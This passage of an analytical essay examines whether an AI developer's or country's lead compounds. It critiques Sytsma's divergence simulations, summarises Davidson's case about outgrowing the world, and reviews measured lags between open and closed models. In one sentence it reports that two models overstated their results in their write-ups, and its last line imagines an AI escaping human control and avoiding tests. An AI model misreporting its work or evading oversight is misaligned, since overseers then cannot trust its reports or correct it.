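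The last figure in the table is implausible. The *logarithm* of the gap grows exponentially, so the leader's growth advantage keeps rising with its lead, and by year 20 the income ratio is growing ninefold a year. Sytsma describes the equations as an approximation around a reference point, but nothing in them keeps the results within the range where that approximation makes sense.

The stable gap depends on scarce hardware. If hardware were plentiful, the bp of 0.08 would exceed the |a|s of 0.0225, and the same economy's income lead would grow to about 1,500-fold in 20 years instead of shrinking to 1.43-fold. A policy of easing the hardware shortage, which a follower might hope would narrow the lead, could therefore widen it.

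### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random, giving every value in a range the same chance.

| Coefficient | Range per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value, and forecasts of a software intelligence explosion |
| b and p | 0 to 1 each | No direct evidence |
| s | 0.09 to 0.36 | The spread of smartphones and other technologies |
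| f | 0.10 to 0.37 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| m | 0.003 to 0.10 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |

The 4,000 runs, each lasting 20 years, cover four lengths of head start and both speeds of capital adjustment. Sytsma counts a run as converging if its gaps would eventually close, and picks out the runs where the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. A gap that large means the leader has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

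| Head start | Converging, fast capital | Converging, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but barely affects the share of runs that converge, because it sets only the initial size of the gap. Whether the gap then grows depends only on the coefficients in the model's equations.

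The remaining 28% or so of runs count as divergent but don't reach a hundredfold gap. In these, the leader's income after 20 years averages only 1.3 times the follower's. That gap is too small to reasonably call dominance, and a government would have trouble telling it apart from one that was about to close.

Technology feeds on itself (a is positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, or 96%. Of the other 82, the hardware loop drives 80 and the development flywheel drives two. The flywheel is so rare partly because growing deployment soon reaches the hardware limit, and Sytsma then attributes the run to the hardware loop. Sytsma also puts every run where a is positive in the intelligence-explosion group, even if a is tiny and most of the effect comes from learning or reinvestment.

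The 96% partly reflects how often *a* is positive. Given its range, *a* should be positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs and negative in about 1,500. So roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology (positive *a*) reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without it. Deployment and reinvestment can entrench a leader by themselves, but with these parameter ranges they seldom do so within 20 years.

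Hundredfold gaps also take longer to form without an intelligence explosion. In a later summary of the results, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years without one, compared with about ten years with one, though some of the latter gaps form in three.

### Intervening after the leader is ahead

Sytsma then restarts the hundredfold runs from the moment the leader becomes five times as rich as the follower, and lets the follower respond. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's advanced chips and its ability to build more computing capacity. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the strongest version of each.

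| Type of run | Response | Hundredfold gaps averted by year 20 | Average delay if not averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Intelligence explosion | Containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years |
| No explosion | Denial | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| No explosion | Containment | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

In the simulations, a late response seems able to break an economic loop but not a technological one, partly because the simulated response has so little effect on technology. Even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while the simulations allow *a* to be as high as 0.50. Denial can therefore make *a* negative only where it started below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. Stealing the leader's methods or damaging its data centres might lower *a* much more, but the simulations don't test either. A separate weakness is that the 92.8% figure rests on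 only about 80 runs.

Sytsma also concludes that early intervention matters more than strong intervention. This fits the explosion runs, where strong denial averts about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early. I don't think it fits the runs without an explosion, where moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raises the share averted from 30% to 93%. In those runs, strong denial also works almost as well after a moderate delay as at the start.

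Denial also requires the follower to control something that the leader needs and can't quickly replace, such as chips or the machines that make them. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not have this leverage unless it had built it up before falling behind.

### How much the ranges decide

The parameter ranges largely determine the share of runs that converge, so that share is weak evidence about AI. When the parameter a is drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, about 62% of draws start with self-reinforcing technology, and all of these diverge by construction. If the other coefficients come from Sytsma's ranges, a little under half of the remaining draws meet the condition for the hardware loop and also diverge. About 20% of all draws then converge, which almost exactly matches the simulations. If the range for a had stopped at zero, just over half would have converged.

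The top of that range therefore deserves a closer look. Sytsma starts with software that doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and assumes that automating AI research makes progress four times as fast. Half of the extra software progress raises the quality of technology in the wider economy, and a quarter of the speed-up never reaches the follower. Multiplying these together gives

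$$1.4 \times (4 - 1) \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \approx 0.53$$

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The last factor is a guess about the very thing in dispute. If all of the speed-up eventually leaked, the same calculation would give zero.

The model also uses this number differently from how it was calculated. The calculation gives the amount by which the logarithm of the technology gap grows each year while only the leader has automated its research, but in the model, a multiplies the gap. If a leader starts 28% ahead and the other loops are ignored, adding 0.53 a year makes its technology 18 times as good as the follower's after five years and about 260 times as good after ten. Using 0.5 as a multiplier gives 21 times after five years but more than ten million billion times after ten. The fixed addition would also end once the follower automated its own research, while the multiplier would continue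 to apply.

The right value for a is far from clear. Gan's calibration, which is based on a scenario rather than measurements, closes gaps about four times as fast as the fastest diffusion Sytsma allows. At today's pace of software progress and an r of 1.5, that would make a about −0.8. But if software doubled every 11 days after full automation, as Davidson and Houlden expect, the research feedback alone would add nearly 8 to a. The plausible range extends well beyond Sytsma's in both directions, and a also changes as progress speeds up, so no constant value can represent it.

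The share of the gap that closes each year might also rise as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that this would turn unbounded divergence into a very large but finite gap. Its size would depend on how fast that share rises, which nobody has measured. Suppose the natural logarithm of the gap initially grows by 15% a year, as in the flywheel example. If that rate falls by five percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm, the gap stops growing at about 20-fold. If it falls by two points, the gap stops growing at about 1,800-fold. A 20-fold gap would leave the leader very rich, while an 1,800-fold gap would leave the follower economically irrelevant, but the original equations predict endless divergence in both cases.

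One of the simplifications may understate divergence rather than exaggerate it. The range for m equates the share of GDP that goes into AI infrastructure with the strength of the feedback from income to hardware. In Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital, by contrast, if both economies invest the same share of their income, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate at which capital wears out, whatever that share is. Applying the same logic to AI hardware would make m equal to f. Then f − m would be zero, and the hardware loop would diverge whenever the leader learned anything from deployment. The simulations may therefore understate the hardware loop, which is the main alternative to an intelligence explosion in their results.

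An appendix relaxes the assumption that AI can replace people completely. If human labour remains important, extra AI adds less to output, so a deployment gap produces a smaller income gap until AI does most of the work. The model leaves out trade, which could widen or narrow the gaps, as well as alliances and loss of control over AI.

The model is most useful for the conditions it gives for preserving a lead. They show that slowing diffusion, deploying AI widely and reinvesting the income can substitute for one another, and they identify what a government would have to measure. The percentages are much less informative because they mostly reflect the parameter space that Sytsma chose to search.

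### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In an essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument for a similar possibility. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Davidson expects this to accelerate growth, although he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

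Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path and the leader's output is 50% larger. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead until output doubles every two years, its lead equals seven doublings, and it produces 128 times as much as the follower. This example applies the constant calendar lag from the case of two identical developers to whole economies.

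Davidson thinks the United States could raise its share of world output from about a quarter to more than half, the share it would need to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the US to about 70%. The comparison is loose because Britain started at 1% and took four centuries to reach 8%. An alliance might pass half more easily, since by Davidson's figures the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of world output.

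No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. The US would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that produce advanced chips. Davidson doesn't think this defeats the argument. If breaking off trade temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half afterwards. When output doubles every year or faster, the loss wouldn't last long. The leader might also get a trade deal that let it keep growing faster just by threatening to cut off trade.

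He finds fairly convincing the objection that technology spreads, as it did to Japan and China during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to help it spread. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. An American company might therefore use its AI to show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the work, the Germans might keep most of the profit, and the German government could tax it.

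In the discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo extended the argument about slow leaks to copying products. People take months or years to work out how a new product works, so if the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal, the copy is obsolete before it is finished. Davidson answered that the follower would also use AI for copying, so copying should speed up about as much as invention. Kokotajlo had assumed a follower without comparable AI, while Davidson had assumed one that could buy it or was only slightly behind. Davidson then accepted that a follower relying on AI six months behind might well copy too slowly during a very fast explosion. But the follower would have time to catch up if building up industry still took many years after the explosion ended.

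The argument depends on whether the industrial growth happens before the follower's AI catches up. Kokotajlo expects this growth to overlap with the software explosion, giving the leader most of the world's useful physical capital within months. Davidson is less sure that robots and factories can multiply that quickly. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the US and its allies extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort, since it could override companies that wanted to sell abroad.

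A leader with a temporary growth advantage could use it to claim resources permanently. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that briefly produced 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, and would still hold them after its rivals' technology caught up. Davidson leaves open whether other countries would let this happen, and whether a country with a smaller majority could take nearly everything.

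A single company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself, because it wouldn't have to restrain competing firms at home. But it would start with far less physical capital. Davidson estimates the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of robots and factories would need them to double every month for nine months to pass that figure. He expects the doubling time to be about a year when AI first reaches human level. It could be much shorter after a software explosion, but he still thinks the company would probably not overtake the rest of the world.

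## Comparing the models with the gaps measured so far

No developer has fully automated its research, so nobody can yet observe what happens to a lead after that. But researchers have measured the gaps between today's developers, and those gaps show how far apart developers would be at the start of any contest and whether leads have grown as progress has sped up.

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so the same figures give a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

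### How far behind the open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka took its score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that the first closed model to score as well, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

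Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. A follower looks closest on release day, because a released model doesn't improve and its lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. It found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own general index from January to late May 2026. Its method favors open models, because it treats an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

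Lags in cybersecurity are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that version four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks against a company's network.

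| Period | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

The table shows no clear trend in either ability, and the changes are small enough that different tests and rules could explain them. Longer histories disagree about when the gap was widest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an Artificial Analysis index and finds a peak of 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 separate benchmarks and finds the gap smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind, a middling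 gap.

The measured gap can depend more on the choice of tests than on the date. Five comparisons of the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced lags ranging from two to eight months.

| Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
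| AISI's simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The last row comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that aren't public. It estimated each model's ability much as examiners estimate a student's, allowing for the difficulty of each question. GPT-5.5, the best model it tested, had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

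*How far behind are open models?* also finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. The three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore understate its lag in general ability.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, shows that a follower's lag can depend on what is measured. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights were released. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed all 41 attempts to turn a browser flaw into an attack that could run any code, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

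### Who is ahead, and what they haven't released

The leading companies are much closer to each other than to the open models. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, first place passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February and back to OpenAI in March. Google held first place for 23 days the first time and 14 days the second. The margins were small. OpenAI retook first place in December by less than one point, while the uncertainty range on each score spanned ten points or more.

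According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place by October, and Google was the closest it had been since February. None of these companies has turned first place on this index into a lasting lead. Anthropic looks more dominant on the index Raschka used, where its models were the first to match Ergo's level, in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's, in September. It also led in December, although another company might have led in between.

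All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a leader uses each new model internally for two months before selling it, while the follower releases its own models immediately. A public lag of three months would then be a real lag of five. Those two extra months matter a lot for self-improvement, because only the leader's researchers can use the new model during that time.

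### Turning a lag into a ratio

If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the ratio between them is

$$2^{L/D}$$

For years, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a three-month lag meant that the leader could handle tasks 1.35 times as long as the follower. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, which raises the ratio for the same lag to about 1.8.

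| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The ratio between leader and follower can therefore grow while the lag stays the same. But any cause of faster progress would have this effect. If every developer bought more chips and moved along the same path twice as fast, a follower that stayed three months behind would face a larger ratio even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

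Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did this conversion with its own estimates, using trends fitted to METR's data. It found a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. In September, the practical difference was fairly narrow, with only closed models able to do jobs of eight to twelve hours. Both open and closed models could do shorter jobs, and neither could reliably do longer ones. At METR's newer doubling time, the same 4.4-month lag would mean a ratio of 2.3.

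These ratios compare task lengths, not values of the software level, A. Bigger training runs also lengthen time horizons. If software accounts for just under half of the growth, as Tadepalli assumed, it contributes a factor of only about 1.3 to the ratio of 1.8.

Small errors in measuring the lag also matter more when progress is fast. If the true lag is between two and four months, the ratio at a 3.6-month doubling time is between 1.5 and 2.2, a wider range than the increase from 1.35 to 1.8.

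Measuring the gap in scores directly avoids the conversion. Epoch AI found that closed models led by an average of 8 points in early 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), compared with about 7 points from 2023 to 2025. The gap may have grown or stayed the same, so the claim that the ratio has risen depends mainly on time horizons doubling faster.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

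Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has the most detailed evidence from inside a leading company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much as without it, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

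Claude has improved fastest at work with a clear measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

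The share of Anthropic's model research and development that AI leads rose 26-fold, from 1% in March to 26% in August. But if AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people still supervise the tasks AI leads and experiments still need chips.

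Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

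The results from Anthropic and Epoch AI are compatible, because a model can be superhuman at making a given piece of code run faster and still be poor at finding a new method. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, so automating the routine work would still speed it up a great deal. But the few steps that AI can't do would then increasingly limit how fast progress goes. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

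Progress in time horizons has clearly sped up, but that doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either, since companies were also buying many more chips. The three Claude models that Anthropic uses to illustrate the trend don't show the acceleration. Their time horizons rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, which is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. These three models don't refute the overall trend, which also includes other companies' models, but they show how much the apparent speed depends on the choice of models.

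### How strong the loop would have to be

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that progress shows no sign of running away. Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

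The best reply is that other reasonable data give a much smaller shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity increases by about 9% per index point, and that this figure is rising. The required gain is 15%, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is a fixed fraction of its size. If the fraction is between 0.1 and 0.2, as Naam's estimate would suggest, the later improvements together add only 11% to 25% to the original one. If it is 0.6, as the figures from Cunningham and colleagues would suggest, they add 150%. The loop would then contribute a lot to progress even though it couldn't yet sustain itself.

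Naam's estimate also describes a loop in which people do most of the work. Mantell and Stewart report a similar result from a test in which six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate its jobs was "not yet". Tadepalli's model implies that automating the first half of research tasks raises the ceiling on output much less than automating the next 40%, so a weak loop today could strengthen quickly later. This depends on AI learning to do the tasks it currently does badly, and the Epoch AI test is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon.

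Even a strong feedback loop wouldn't necessarily favour the leader, because rivals can buy much of the same AI help. The speed-up could widen a lead only through the extra help a developer gets from models nobody else can use, and no published figure measures that extra help separately.

### What followers depend on

A follower needs chips, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips that they couldn't import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

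Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. If a developer releases a model every six months and each one is two months behind at release, the lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. Smaller upgrades between major releases would reduce these lags, but a company with fewer chips would probably also be further behind at each release.

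Followers may also depend on the leader's models. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Over the following months, US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI acted against distillation.

Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months, which some people took as a sign that the companies couldn't keep up without distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the answer to that doubt. Artificial Analysis expected the model's release to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its main index from 12 points to 3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model also passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index.

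This is weak evidence that Moonshot can progress without distillation. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a version of July's Kimi K3 with further training, so anything Moonshot had learned from American models before the crackdown could have carried over. A model that Moonshot trained from scratch after losing access would be a better test.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at cyberattacks. American companies restrict these abilities in the models they sell, so a follower that learned mainly from those models' answers would have few good examples to copy. A follower might also choose not to develop the skill. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot's decision can't account for the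 gap of six to seven months that Barry measured, because that measurement was of a Z.ai model.

### Signs that a lead is compounding

The clearest sign of a self-reinforcing lead would be the leader improving by a larger percentage than its follower over the same months, and by a growing margin as the gap widened, while the ratio of their chip stocks stayed the same. Evaluators would have to use private tests and include unreleased models. They would also need data from several rounds of releases, since one good model can change the gap by months.

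A leading company could itself look for an earlier sign by giving some research teams its newest internal model and others only the best model on sale, then comparing their progress. If the internal model's advantage grew with each generation, the leader would be gaining something its rivals couldn't buy. If the advantage stayed small, selling access would be spreading most of the benefit.

A rising ratio is weaker evidence when the lag is constant, because everyone might be moving faster. A longer lag could be misleading too, because when two developers have equal chips and share nothing, the lag stays the same even during an intelligence explosion. If the Chinese lag grew from three months to a year after the new chip rule, the most likely cause would be the chip shortage, followed by better secrecy at the leading companies. Either cause would seriously hurt the follower, but the growing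 lag wouldn't show that r was above 1.

### Signs that a lead is eroding

A lead is eroding if the ratio falls on private tests, including long and difficult tasks. If the follower kept gaining after it lost access to the leader's models, that would be especially strong evidence, because the gains would have to come from its own research. If the follower repeatedly reached new abilities first, it would have taken the lead.

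A shorter lag doesn't rule out a self-reinforcing lead, because faster progress shortens the lag even when the ratio stays the same. With some leakage and an r above 1, the lag can shrink while the ratio grows.

Older tests can also make a follower seem to have caught up, because when a test is nearly solved, a large difference in time or ability shows up as only a point or two. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5 on a set of benchmarks from that period, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier.

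Trends in the lag are no safer to extrapolate. Dborin's *Prediction* used a plot of the gap between open and closed models to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla found that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast could easily fail too.

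Public rankings would mislead most dangerously if the leader stopped releasing models. A follower three months behind would soon match the leader's last public model. The rankings would then show no gap, even though the leader could be using much better models for its own research. An AI system that had escaped human control would be even harder to track, since it would have no reason to take part in benchmark tests.
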